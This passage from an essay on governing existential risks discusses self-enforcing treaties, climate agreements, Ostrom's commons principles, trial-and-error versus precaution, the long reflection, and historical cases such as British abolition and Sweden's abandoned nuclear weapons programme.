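Restraint can also come about without much reasoning. Maas found that governments dropped some projects because they thought them unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and others because of political instability, infighting or diplomatic haggling. Only a few decisions seemed to reflect genuine concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure. Maas still thinks governments showed more restraint than self-interest alone would predict. The variety of causes gives lawmakers more ways to stop a project, but it also makes the record weaker evidence of deliberation, because a project that ends over a quarrel between ministries was not stopped by reasoning.

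Geoengineering research shows how hard it can be to tell a considered judgment from a taboo. For years climate scientists hardly published on the subject. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. AI Impacts infers that a prestigious scientist can greatly influence a technology at an early stage. But if one person could reopen the subject so quickly, the earlier silence was probably due more to custom than to a careful comparison of the options.

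Public opposition often involves reasons, and regulators write some of them into rules, but the rules can still be bad. AI Impacts considers public support for the current nuclear safety regime "gravely mistaken", and the ban on strep A trials may have led to many deaths. The catalogues are therefore better evidence that societies can stop than that they stop for good reasons.

They also contain few cases in which rivals jointly held back from something both badly wanted. Bess opposes technological determinism, but he judges that past efforts to control the gravest dangers fell far short because each nation was still fending for itself. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) argued for restraint on superintelligent machines unless people could show them to be stable and obedient, but admitted that there would be strong incentives to "shove aside all restraint". He proposes building global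 institutions gradually, over a century or more, and making narrower agreements in the meantime. In *Wise Governance for Nukes and Pandemics*, Bess (2022) proposes one such agreement on surveillance that could track missile submarines in real time. A state that could not hide its submarines could no longer be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, so each side has reason both to keep its own surveillance and to want its rival to give it up.

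## The view that agreements hold when they change incentives

Bess's proposal on submarines would leave each side tempted to keep its own surveillance. People who hold the third position want governments to focus their reasoning on terms that remove such temptations. Economists call an agreement self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it even when no higher authority can compel them to.

The idea has a military version. *The Future of Arms Control*, published in 1961, treats war and the preparations for it as a game in which one side's gain need not be the other's loss, so even enemies can both benefit from a lower risk of war. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin based *Strategy and Arms Control*, published the same year, on this common interest. Schelling had already argued in 1960, in an essay reprinted as *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005), that a government could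 work with its enemies to improve its own military position. If two states could each destroy the other's missiles by firing first, both would have reason to fire early in a crisis. If they agree on measures that protect both sides' missiles, neither gains much by firing first, and each wants the measures to continue for its own safety. Such an agreement might not reduce the number of weapons. It may also require inspections, and Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that inspections thorough enough to catch cheating can reveal too much.

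In an agreement between two parties, each can respond directly if the other breaches it, but when many countries share a problem, a country that leaves the agreement may still benefit from what the others do.

### Why voluntary treaties stay small or shallow

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, by the economist Scott Barrett (1994), found that such treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource. An example with payoffs from Barrett and Dannenberg's *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2019) shows why. Five identical countries each decide whether to cut their pollution. Every country gets 2 for each country that cuts, including itself, and a country that doesn't cut gets an extra 5.

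If no country cuts, each gets 5, and if all five cut, each gets 10. But if only four cut, the fifth gets 13. Whatever the others do, a country gets 3 more by not cutting, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

Three of the countries could still form a treaty. Each member would get 6, compared with 5 if nobody cut. If one left, the other two would get only 4 each by continuing to cut, so they would stop, and the one that left would get 5. Each member therefore stays. A treaty of four would not last. Its members would get 8 each, but one that left would get 11, because the remaining three would still do better by continuing (6 each) than by stopping (5 each). A member stays only if its leaving would make the others stop cutting, and they would stop only if continuing left them worse off.

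Larger gains from cooperation make this worse. If the 2 in the example becomes 4, full cooperation gives each country 20 instead of 5, but the stable treaty shrinks to two members, because two countries already do better by cutting and would keep cutting if a third left. If the 2 becomes 1.2, all five countries sign and stay, but each gains only 1. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found that full cooperation fails with as few as three countries for some problems but is possible with 200 for others.

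Governments can also get more signatures by asking for less. Nordhaus (2015) reports in *Climate Clubs* that almost all studies of climate coalitions find that they have few members or make only small emissions cuts. As more countries join, the carbon price that is best for the group rises further above the one each member would choose alone, and the temptation to leave grows. In Nordhaus's simplest model, ten identical countries would form five pairs, and the average carbon price would be twice the level without a treaty but only a fifth of the efficient level.

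### How a trade penalty changes the choice

Now suppose the treaty's members put tariffs on outsiders, who retaliate. Each tariff war between a member and an outsider lowers both countries' payoffs by 2, and outsiders trade freely with one another. The table gives one country's payoffs, using the original figures.

| Other countries that cut | Not cutting, no tariffs | Cutting, no tariffs | Staying out, with tariffs | Joining, with tariffs |
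|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 | −6 |
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 5 | −2 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 13 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

If the other four have joined, the tariffs reduce the country's payoff for staying out from 13 to 5, so it now does better by joining. It would still do worse by joining alone. The tariffs have turned the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which a country does better by joining once at least three others have joined.

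A minimum participation clause can get countries past that point. Suppose the treaty takes effect only when four countries have ratified it. Ratifying then never leaves a country worse off. If fewer than three others have ratified, it has no obligations yet and still gets 5. If three have, its ratification brings the treaty into force and it gets 6, and if four have, it gets 10. The clause is much less effective without the tariffs. Five countries might declare that their treaty will lapse if any of them leaves, but the remaining four could get 8 each by signing a new one, so the declaration isn't believable.

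Barrett and Dannenberg tested linked agreements of this kind in a laboratory. Groups tried tying trade to the public good less often when this required a majority large enough to make joining worthwhile than when one player's vote was enough, but they were more likely to coordinate. On balance, the majority rule left players better off.

Technical standards can have a similar effect without a tariff, as the history of oil dumping at sea suggests. Governments negotiated agreements to limit dumping in 1926 and 1935, but neither came into force. A 1954 treaty did, but governments could not enforce its limits, even after amending it twice. In the 1970s they turned to rules about how tankers were built, such as requiring separate tanks for oil and ballast water. Coastal states had reason to keep tankers that broke these rules out of their ports. Each country that adopted the standard therefore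 made old-style tankers less useful, which gave other countries a reason to adopt the standard too. The agreements that set these rules took effect in 1983, and Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, considers them a great success. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer relied on trade restrictions instead.

### What Ostrom found in local groups

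The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, including the fishers of Alanya. Many had written their own rules and kept them for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom identified eight conditions that such lasting arrangements tended to meet:

1. Everyone knows where the resource ends and who may use it.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more.
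3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help change them.
4. Monitors watch both the resource and its users, and answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
6. Users have a cheap and quick way to settle disputes.
7. Governments recognise the users' right to organise themselves.
8. For large resources, local bodies work within larger ones.

Ostrom gives talk and trust more weight than Barrett does. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2010) reports experiments in which people took less from a shared resource when they could simply talk to each other, although standard game theory predicts that talk should make no difference. Mongabay's *Can Elinor Ostrom's revolutionary ideas halt climate change* (2014) quotes Ostrom as saying that people cooperate readily when they trust others to reciprocate, and that without trust even heavy threats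 achieve little.

Yet the list includes monitors and penalties, and people seem reluctant to set up penalties. In an experiment in *Learning from regulatory failure* (2024), 96 per cent of groups agreed on a plan to conserve a shared resource, but only about a third agreed on any way to enforce it. The typical group with enforcement scored 398 tokens, compared with 358 for the rest. Since the groups chose whether to have enforcement, those that accepted penalties may have been more cooperative to begin with.

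These conditions are hard to apply to the whole world, because no treaty can exclude a country from a stable climate the way a village can exclude strangers from its fishing grounds.

### From Kyoto to Paris

Climate change is the failure this position explains best. In 1988 a conference in Toronto proposed cutting the world's carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2005, but by 2004 emissions had risen 32 per cent. Barrett remarks that because everyone was responsible for meeting the global target, no one was.

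The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave industrialised countries individual limits that would have cut their emissions by about 5 per cent on average between 2008 and 2012. Barrett argues that a climate treaty has to attract nearly every country, make members comply and require large cuts, and that Kyoto did none of these. The United States stayed out. China and India joined because the treaty required no cuts from them, and Russia had a limit well above its emissions. Canada ratified, but in 2005 its emissions were about 30 per cent over its target.

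Kyoto did have a penalty. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country also had to consent to its limit for that period, so it could insist on a generous one. It could also fail to comply again, and the parties never made the penalty binding.

Barrett contrasts this with a dispute at the World Trade Organization. The United States imposed tariffs on steel in 2002, and the organisation ruled against them. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. In this case, the injured party could punish the violator itself, without hurting anyone else.

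The Paris Agreement of 2015 largely abandoned compulsion. Governments choose their own pledges, and others review them. Barrett (2016) describes an experiment in which this kind of review led players to set higher targets and pledge more, but not to contribute more.

Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports the UN Environment Programme's latest figures, which put global emissions in 2025 at the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. If governments keep all their current pledges, emissions will fall by 11 to 15 per cent by 2035, to roughly 50 to 52 billion tonnes. Warming will now exceed the Paris goal of 1.5°C, and keeping the excess as small as possible would take a cut of 45 per cent, to about 32 billion tonnes. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and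 2035 targets. It finds that collective progress has essentially stalled for five years. Xinhua's *Extended COP31 concludes in Türkiye without overarching deal* (2026) reports that the latest UN climate conference, in Antalya in November 2026, ended without an overall agreement.

Emissions growth has slowed since Paris, from an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, though cheaper clean energy could account for much of the slowdown. The failure may also have causes other than weak treaty design. Barrett concedes that the ozone problem was cheaper to solve and harmed every country, while gradual warming benefits some. The climate talks fit the theory well, but governments never agreed to a treaty with real penalties, so the talks cannot show that one would have worked.

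### States that refuse the terms

A powerful state can reject the design itself. The United States refused to ratify Kyoto and left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) had estimated that this withdrawal would add about 0.1°C to projected warming. Tariffs also do less harm to a country that depends little on trade. If each tariff war in the example reduced such a country's payoff by 0.5 instead of 2, it would get 11 by staying out when the other four had joined, and 10 by joining. Its partners could raise the tariffs, but Barrett notes that threats usually become less believable as they become more severe.

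Trade penalties can look like bullying, too. At Antalya, many developing countries complained about unilateral trade measures such as the European Union's charge on carbon-intensive imports, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026). That account comes from an advocacy group that largely blames the European Union for the collapse of the talks. Nordhaus calculated that quite low tariffs could hold a large climate club together, but he assumed that outsiders would not retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg think no country could credibly promise not to retaliate.

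Barrett proposes dividing the problem into smaller agreements. Aluminium is a promising place to start, because twelve countries make 82 per cent of it and the industry uses only two smelting technologies. Rich countries would help poorer ones pay for cleaner production, and tariffs on countries that still refused would then seem fairer. This might work for aluminium, but it offers less hope for a weapon that a powerful state considers essential to its security, because the state could more easily give up some of its trade than the weapon. The steel dispute was an easier case because the United States never considered leaving the World Trade Organization.

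### Agreement on the danger

A treaty's success can also depend on whether the parties agree on what they are trying to avoid, as Barrett (2013) shows in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. Suppose a catastrophe would cost every country 100, and each country's share of the effort to prevent it costs 3. If all of them know that the catastrophe will happen unless everyone contributes, a country that holds back saves 3 and loses 100. Everyone therefore contributes, and the treaty only has to help countries coordinate, without penalties.

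If nobody knows where the threshold lies, one country's share might reduce the chance of catastrophe by just 2 percentage points. A country that holds back then saves 3 and loses 2 on average, even though its contribution would be worth 10 to the five countries together, so they are back in a prisoner's dilemma. In Barrett's model, coordination normally collapses when the threshold is uncertain, while uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be makes little difference. Fear of such a catastrophe "strengthens the imperative to cooperate without improving the prospects for collective action".

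Locating a threshold precisely may therefore do more for an agreement than showing that crossing it would be even worse than people thought. For many dangers, nobody can locate the threshold in advance. Governments can sometimes agree on what to do without an exact limit. Their first treaty on the ozone layer set no common target and only required them to take appropriate measures, and the rules for tankers did not depend on knowing how much oil the sea could absorb. But governments had to regard oil pollution as harmful before they would pay for better ships, and to reach an agreement about a new technology, they would have to be persuaded of a harm that nobody had yet seen.

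## The view that trial and error works better than collective planning

People who hold the fourth position doubt that governments can foresee such harms well enough to plan for them. They think societies learn more by acting on a small scale, watching the results and correcting their mistakes. The idea comes largely from mid-twentieth-century arguments about economic planning and public administration, and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky later applied it to dangerous technology.

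### What planners cannot know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much of the knowledge a planner needs never exists in one place. It consists of facts about particular times and places, such as which ship is about to sail half empty, and the people who know them may never write them down. Prices let others act on these facts without learning them. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, though most of them don't know why the price rose. A committee could debate the use of tin for months and allocate it less well. But Hayek was writing about the use of resources, and the price of a chemical does not normally include the risk that its manufacture imposes on strangers, so people who rely on prices may get no warning of that kind of danger.

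The philosopher Karl Popper made a related argument for "piecemeal social engineering" in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Under this approach, a government changes one institution at a time, compares the result with what it expected, and adjusts. Rebuilding a whole society from a blueprint changes so many things at once that nobody can tell which measure caused which result. It also needs a powerful central government, which tends to suppress complaints and so lose the information that would reveal its mistakes. Popper thought people could agree more easily on which evils were urgent than on what an ideal society would look like.

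Officials face the same difficulty in ordinary policy. Lindblom (1959), in *The science of "muddling" through*, imagined an administrator who has to set policy on inflation. To do this thoroughly, the administrator would rank all the relevant values, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, and then rate every possible policy by how well it served them. Lindblom called this the "root" method and thought it could work only for very simple problems. In practice, officials use a "branch" method, in which they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the current one, choose one, and revise it later.

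People can agree on a small policy change without first agreeing on values. In one of Lindblom's examples, liberals in Congress supported more old-age insurance because they wanted a stronger welfare state, and conservatives supported it because it would weaken union demands for private pensions. This is still a modest kind of deliberation, since people compare options and give reasons. Making decisions in small steps helps less when the steps together lead somewhere dangerous, as in an arms buildup, where each addition to an arsenal may look like a minor change from the year before.

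### Wildavsky on safety

Four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) wrote *Trial Without Error*, a letter attacking the idea that a technology must be proved safe before anyone uses it. The steam engine would have failed that test. First models are rarely reliable, and engineers make later ones safer by finding out what goes wrong, so fewer trials leave more errors uncorrected.

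Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, preventing dangers before they occur, from resilience, the capacity to overcome unexpected difficulties once they arise. Conceivable dangers are endless, and money spent guarding against them is not available for the one that nobody thought of. Precautions also raise costs, which small producers can least afford. Production then moves to a few large organisations that all respond in the same way. Familiar accidents may become rarer, but an unexpected one is more likely to be catastrophic. Wildavsky therefore wanted a country to use several sources of energy, and would have limited nuclear power if it had threatened to dominate the industry.

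The letter also criticises the habit of estimating a risk and then erring on the side of caution. An estimate already weighs each outcome by how bad it would be, so extra caution counts the badness twice.

Wildavsky accepted that anticipation is sometimes necessary. The letter recommends guarding against the most likely or most dangerous evils and relying on resilience for the rest. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that when the slightest error could spread through a system and cause a catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. *Searching for Safety* (1988) likewise accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, though it holds that resilience is usually better.

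### When the first error is the last

Existential risks seem to belong in the category that Wildavsky set aside, since nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe. Bostrom concluded in 2002 that societies must foresee new kinds of threat and pay for prevention before anyone has been harmed, because a demonstration of the danger "might itself be the end".

A good safety record is also less reassuring for an existential risk than for an ordinary hazard. If each use of a technology carries a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity, there is about an even chance of surviving 69 uses. Anyone alive after that will see a perfect record, with no errors to learn from, and the next use will be as dangerous as the first.

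Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists could not safely settle the question by trial and error, so they had to rely on calculation. Ignition was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first human-made existential risk, because people have to act on what they know at the time.

In 2013 Bostrom pointed out that when an analysis gives a very low probability of disaster, the chance of a hidden flaw in the analysis may be much higher. Suppose physicists calculate a risk of one in a million, but their reasoning has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is one in a hundred. The total risk is then about 11 in a million. This is a reason for extra caution that does not count the badness of the disaster twice. It also supports Wildavsky's doubts about planning, because people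 who cannot learn from experience have only theory to go on.

Bostrom accepted that getting precautions right the first time is "a tall order", and that few institutions can do it consistently. Less capable institutions might exaggerate speculative dangers to justify aggression or restrictions on civil liberties, and could increase existential risk. So both writers distrust ordinary institutions as planners, but they disagree about how many dangers can be handled only by planning.

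### Smaller disasters as warnings

A supporter of trial and error can reply that smaller failures will usually come before a final catastrophe, and that people can learn from them. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the sociologist Steve Fuller denies both that humans are powerful enough to build a weapon that kills everyone and that they are too weak to recover from their mistakes. In another IEET essay, he calls it much more likely that a disaster would kill a large part of humanity than all of it. Survivors could learn from such a disaster, but the loss of life would be terrible, and humanity's prospects might still be permanently ruined.

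The record of industrial hazards gives this reply some support. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) asked whether the United States had avoided catastrophe from risky civilian technologies, despite close calls, by luck alone or partly through deliberate precautions. They looked at toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA research, damage to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, *Handbook of ways to cope with technological risks*, lists trial and error among the strategies they found. Other countries were less fortunate, as Bhopal and Chernobyl show. But people could still investigate both accidents afterwards, so this record is limited evidence about technologies whose first serious failure might be final.

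Only some dangers have smaller versions to learn from. Bostrom acknowledged in a note that small meteors help scientists estimate the risk from large ones, but thought that most serious existential risks had no precedent. His own survey describes a near-precedent, in which Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated animals and half the vaccinated ones. A similar change might make human smallpox deadlier. The accident harmed no people and gave clear warning of what genetic engineering could do, but the researchers soon published the work openly, where anyone planning a weapon could read it. If machines that could copy themselves in the wild escaped even once, they could destroy humanity.

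People also have to interpret a warning correctly. Early failures of a new technology may look clumsy and harmless, according to *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*. A near miss can persuade one person that the danger is real and another that it was exaggerated, and the near misses of the Cold War have had both effects.

Suppose a technology will eventually destroy humanity unless people correct it after an earlier failure. If the first serious failure has a 90 per cent chance of being survivable, and people then have a 50 per cent chance of learning enough to prevent the final one, humanity has a 45 per cent chance of surviving (0.9 × 0.5). Further survivable failures would improve the odds, but someone who expects many of them could still reject trial and error because they think societies often fail to learn. Historical evidence is needed to judge how often that happens.

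Waiting has an advantage because people usually understand a technology better later on. The economist Robin Hanson gave this reason in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) for not putting much effort into the risks of artificial intelligence at that point. But a technology may be harder to control by the time people understand it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that this tension varies between issues, and that societies tend to manage a risk better when they know how it would cause harm, even if the technology is new. Understanding the mechanism can therefore partly substitute for experience, and the physicists of 1945 relied on such understanding.

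### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill want humanity to rely on reasoning far more than Lindblom thought possible. They propose a "long reflection", a period in which people would work out what is ultimately valuable before making choices they could not undo, such as settling other star systems or redesigning human biology.

Ord describes three stages. Humanity first reaches "existential security", where existential risk is low and stays low. It then holds the long reflection, and only afterwards sets out to achieve its potential. The reflection is meant to prevent a later kind of irreversible mistake, in which a safe and powerful civilisation commits itself to bad values. It is not a way of getting through the present dangers, because humanity would have to bring those under control first.

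MacAskill's argument starts from past moral errors. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet defended slavery, and people today probably hold some beliefs that will look as bad to their descendants. In an interview quoted in Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, MacAskill imagines perhaps 10 billion people debating moral questions for 10,000 years, a small part of a history that might last billions of years.

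Hanson (2021), in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, objects that large changes seldom come from a single decision that someone could postpone. Many small choices, made by people who influence one another, add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. To prevent this for centuries, an authority would have to control ordinary life far more closely than one that only prevented nuclear war or pandemics. Hanson thinks such an authority would deserve to be called a world government. People would also grow used to a static society and come to admire it. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it indefinitely by blocking every proposal to end it.

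In passages that Hanson quotes, Ord warns that a world state with a single point of control could become totalitarian or make bad values permanent. He prefers the "bare minimum" of binding rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. Those rules might be enough for existential security, but Hanson objects that they would not stop society from drifting during the reflection. Defenders could allow the drift and forbid only a few drastic steps, but then the people who made the final decision would have values that nobody had deliberately chosen.

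Stocker adds that the reflection would be hard to sustain. If the first group to settle the galaxy would gain a great deal, each group has reason to leave the reflection early, especially if it expects others to do the same. Preventing this would take authoritarian institutions, and creating them would itself be one of the momentous choices the reflection was supposed to examine.

People also may not reason best when little else changes. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that restricting physical progress could weaken people's ability to make moral progress. This resembles Wildavsky's case against trial without error, applied to ethics, because people may learn what is wrong with a way of life partly by living it.

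### The danger of global authority

Even a much shorter effort to prevent catastrophe might require great power. Bostrom (2002) imagines that a laboratory has just built a machine that can assemble almost anything atom by atom. Others will soon have one, and self-copying weapons will be much easier to make than defences against them. Bostrom would restrict the machines until defences existed, and would use force as a last resort against states that refused to comply. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) describes his later proposal to respond to some possible technologies with constant worldwide surveillance, perhaps with everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones.

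Bostrom conceded in 2013 that a global surveillance system without adequate safeguards would itself be a serious existential risk, because a repressive regime might use it to hold power permanently. Cremer and Kemp think governments are prone to such abuses. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and it became a basis for mass surveillance. The threat of nuclear war led the country to give the president sole power to launch its nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study that found more people died in natural disasters where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the disaster's severity. Governments that were already coping badly may have used more of those powers, so the study does not show that the powers caused the deaths.

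The risk depends heavily on how long the authority lasts. Suppose it has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny. The risk would be about 1 per cent over a ten-year pause and 63 per cent over a thousand years, and tyranny would be almost certain over MacAskill's 10,000 years. Good safeguards could greatly reduce the yearly risk, but in a long reflection they would have to work for longer than any government has lasted.

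Unlike Hanson, Cremer and Kemp want more collective deliberation now, with assemblies of ordinary citizens judging which risks are worth taking. They object that Ord's plan puts the stages in the wrong order, since people must decide what humanity's potential is before they can protect it. Nearly everyone can agree that extinction would be bad, but beyond that, values differ. Someone who hopes technology will transform human life would see a long halt to progress as a disaster, while someone else may see it as safety. Cremer and Kemp would also consider stopping some dangerous technologies, an option they think many writers on existential risk dismiss too quickly.

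However, if people could build a catastrophic weapon cheaply and in secret, inspectors would have to look almost everywhere to enforce a ban. Prevention would then be necessary under Wildavsky's exception for unrecoverable errors, but it would require the kind of central power that Popper feared.

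## Three government decisions tested

If societies have reasoned their way to large decisions before, they are more likely to be able to plan for an existential risk. The catalogues of restraint list decisions but give little detail on how governments reached them. Three of the strongest candidates for decisions made by reasoning are Britain's abolition of the slave trade and slavery, Sweden's refusal to build nuclear weapons, and the American renunciation of biological weapons. In each case a government decided mainly for itself, and humanity's survival did not depend on the result. All three were therefore easier than an agreement between rivals about an existential risk.

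### Britain and slavery

Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves taken across the Atlantic. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and in 1833 it voted to free the slaves in Britain's West Indian colonies. By the 1770s few people in Britain still defended slavery on principle, but hardly anyone campaigned against it until the 1780s. In 1787 a committee in London began to coordinate local groups, which published accounts of the horrors of the trade and collected signatures. They sent Parliament 102 petitions in 1788. In 1791 and 1792 they sent 519 more, signed by about 390,000 people, equal to nearly a fifth of the adult male population.

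Only about thirty members of the House of Commons were firmly committed to abolition, and about as many to the planters and slave traders, so the outcome depended on members without a fixed position. The Commons rejected abolition in 1791 and voted for it in 1792, but the House of Lords shelved the measure. Then the French Revolution made every reform look dangerous, and abolition bills failed narrowly for more than a decade. By 1806 that fear had receded, and Napoleon had restored slavery in the French colonies, so Britain could now use abolition to demonstrate its moral superiority. The prime minister, William Pitt, died that January, and the next government was determined to pass abolition. The main arguments had been familiar since 1792, so the timing of abolition owed a good deal to accident.

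Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that ending its own slave trade and slavery, and then suppressing other countries' slave trades, cost Britain an average of 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. About 5,000 Britons also died, mainly of disease. By comparison, rich countries gave 0.23 per cent of their income in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

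Most of that estimate is income Britain did not earn, so it depends on assumptions about how trade would have developed without abolition. Lost income from the slave trade accounts for 0.55 percentage points and lost exports to the West Indies for 0.54, while government spending on patrols, diplomacy and compensation for slave owners accounts for only 0.14. The published items add up to 1.95 per cent, not the estimate's total of 1.78. The difference equals the entry for lost exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the entry for the slave trade. But government spending and the higher price of sugar alone come to 0.38 per cent, still more than the aid figure.

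Many people knew that abolition would cost them money. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade although they expected to lose exports to Africa. In 1833 Parliament voted £20 million in compensation for slave owners, which officials expected to require a 4 per cent rise in taxes for ten years.

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that abolition had economic causes, because the sugar colonies were already in decline and abolition suited the new industrial capitalism. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Parliament had attacked a slave economy that was still growing. The figures support Drescher's account of 1807. British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and their share was rising. The West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21 per cent between 1803 and 1807. Kaufmann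 and Pape regard the decline thesis as discredited.

Williams's explanation is more plausible for 1833, by which time the planters were in decline. The number of their firm supporters in the Commons fell from between 35 and 56 in the mid-1820s to between 12 and 19 in 1833. But the abolition of the slave trade in 1807 had caused much of the planters' decline. In the 35 years after 1807, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

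Votes and political survival explain more than sugar does. Kaufmann and Pape argue that in 1807 conservatives needed to look responsive to public opinion, and abolition threatened them less than electoral reform did. In 1832 the Great Reform Act extended the vote, and Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the Church of England and formed the core of the antislavery movement, became about 21 per cent of the electorate. Between 140 and 200 of the MPs elected that year had pledged to support emancipation. In 1833 campaigners delivered 5,020 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters. Parliament still insisted on compensating slave owners, over the objections of most abolitionists, because its wealthy members feared that emancipation without compensation would set a precedent against private property.

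So politicians' interests explain much of what Parliament did, which weakens the case on the cost test, but they do not explain why so many voters cared. The Dissenters gained almost nothing materially and paid more for sugar. Their reasons were religious, including a belief that slavery kept Africans from salvation and a fear that God would punish the whole nation for it. Wanting to avoid divine punishment is selfish, but the Dissenters had come to expect it through religious argument. That argument persuaded a large minority of the public, whose votes then swayed the government.

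People enslaved in the colonies could not vote and influenced Parliament mostly by rebelling. After a revolt in Jamaica in 1831, planters' militias killed hundreds of black people, burned Methodist and Baptist churches, and tried to court-martial two missionaries. Kaufmann and Pape think these reprisals mattered because they disgusted the British public. Williams gave the revolts themselves more weight, and thought that by 1833 the choice was between emancipation from above and emancipation from below. The abolitionist Thomas Buxton warned the Commons in 1832 that there would be civil war in the colonies if slavery continued. If ministers acted mainly because they feared another revolt, the crisis explanation accounts for much of the 1833 decision, but not the 1807 one.

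Parliament's decisions lasted, but they took a long time to end the trade. Other countries' ships continued it, and traders took an average of 525,000 slaves across the Atlantic in each decade from 1811 to 1850. Britain signed treaties, offered bribes, searched Portuguese and Brazilian ships without permission, and in 1850 burned slave ships in Brazilian harbours. The trade did not end until 1867. Attempts in Britain to withdraw the expensive patrols had failed. *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes Gwee and Tan's study of the parliamentary votes on the patrols, which found that support came mainly from principled opposition to slavery. But the public would pay only so much. In 1846 Parliament ended the duties that protected sugar grown without slaves, and demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba rose sharply.

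Within Britain, argument and votes led to the abolition of the slave trade. But Brazil and Cuba gave up the trade under British pressure, so the case is poor evidence that states can persuade one another.

### Sweden and the bomb

Sweden had spent more than twenty years preparing to build a nuclear weapon, though it had no large trade to give up. A few weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Sweden's military leaders asked the new defence research agency to study how the country might use the technology. The state then designed its civilian nuclear power programme so that the reactors could also supply plutonium for weapons. Researchers planned for 100 tactical bombs, mainly for use against an invading army. According to *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter, 2010), Sweden eventually reached the point where it could have produced weapons within a few years, but it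 still lacked a plant to extract plutonium and a reliable supply of heavy water for the reactors.

The public debate began in 1954, when Sweden's commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, called for nuclear weapons. The Conservatives agreed and the Liberals were inclined to agree, while the governing Social Democrats were divided. Inga Thorsson, who led the party's women's federation, became the most forceful opponent. The prime minister, Tage Erlander, had studied physics and at first favoured the bomb. In February 1956 he persuaded the party's board to postpone the decision until 1958, arguing that nobody yet knew enough about production and that a Swedish bomb might disrupt disarmament talks. Thorsson and a cabinet minister, Ulla Lindström, walked out of the meeting.

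The delay gave both sides time. Swedish newspapers and magazines published nearly 3,000 articles on the question between 1954 and 1959. Writers, academics and church leaders started a campaign against the bomb. The Social Democrats set up a committee with members from both camps, and it recommended waiting until at least the mid-1960s. In 1957, 40 per cent of Swedes supported nuclear weapons and 36 per cent opposed them. By 1965, only 17 per cent supported them and 69 per cent opposed them.

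Erlander's opinion changed too. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) traces his first doubts to 1957. In 1961 he told the foreign minister, Östen Undén, that nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable and the world less safe. Erlander later recalled needing "considerable years of reading, discussing and thinking" to reach a satisfactory position. That quotation comes from a politician's memoirs, but his diary also records the uncertainty. The British case has no comparable record of a decision maker changing their mind.

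The debate was less open than it looked. In 1958 parliament paid for research on protecting Sweden from nuclear attack, and the committee later ruled out any research aimed directly at making a bomb. But scientists continued to study weapons design and work out what production would cost. Jonter calls protection research a cover for preparations that would let Sweden move quickly if policy changed. Postponement also suited Erlander because it kept his party, the Social Democrats, from splitting.

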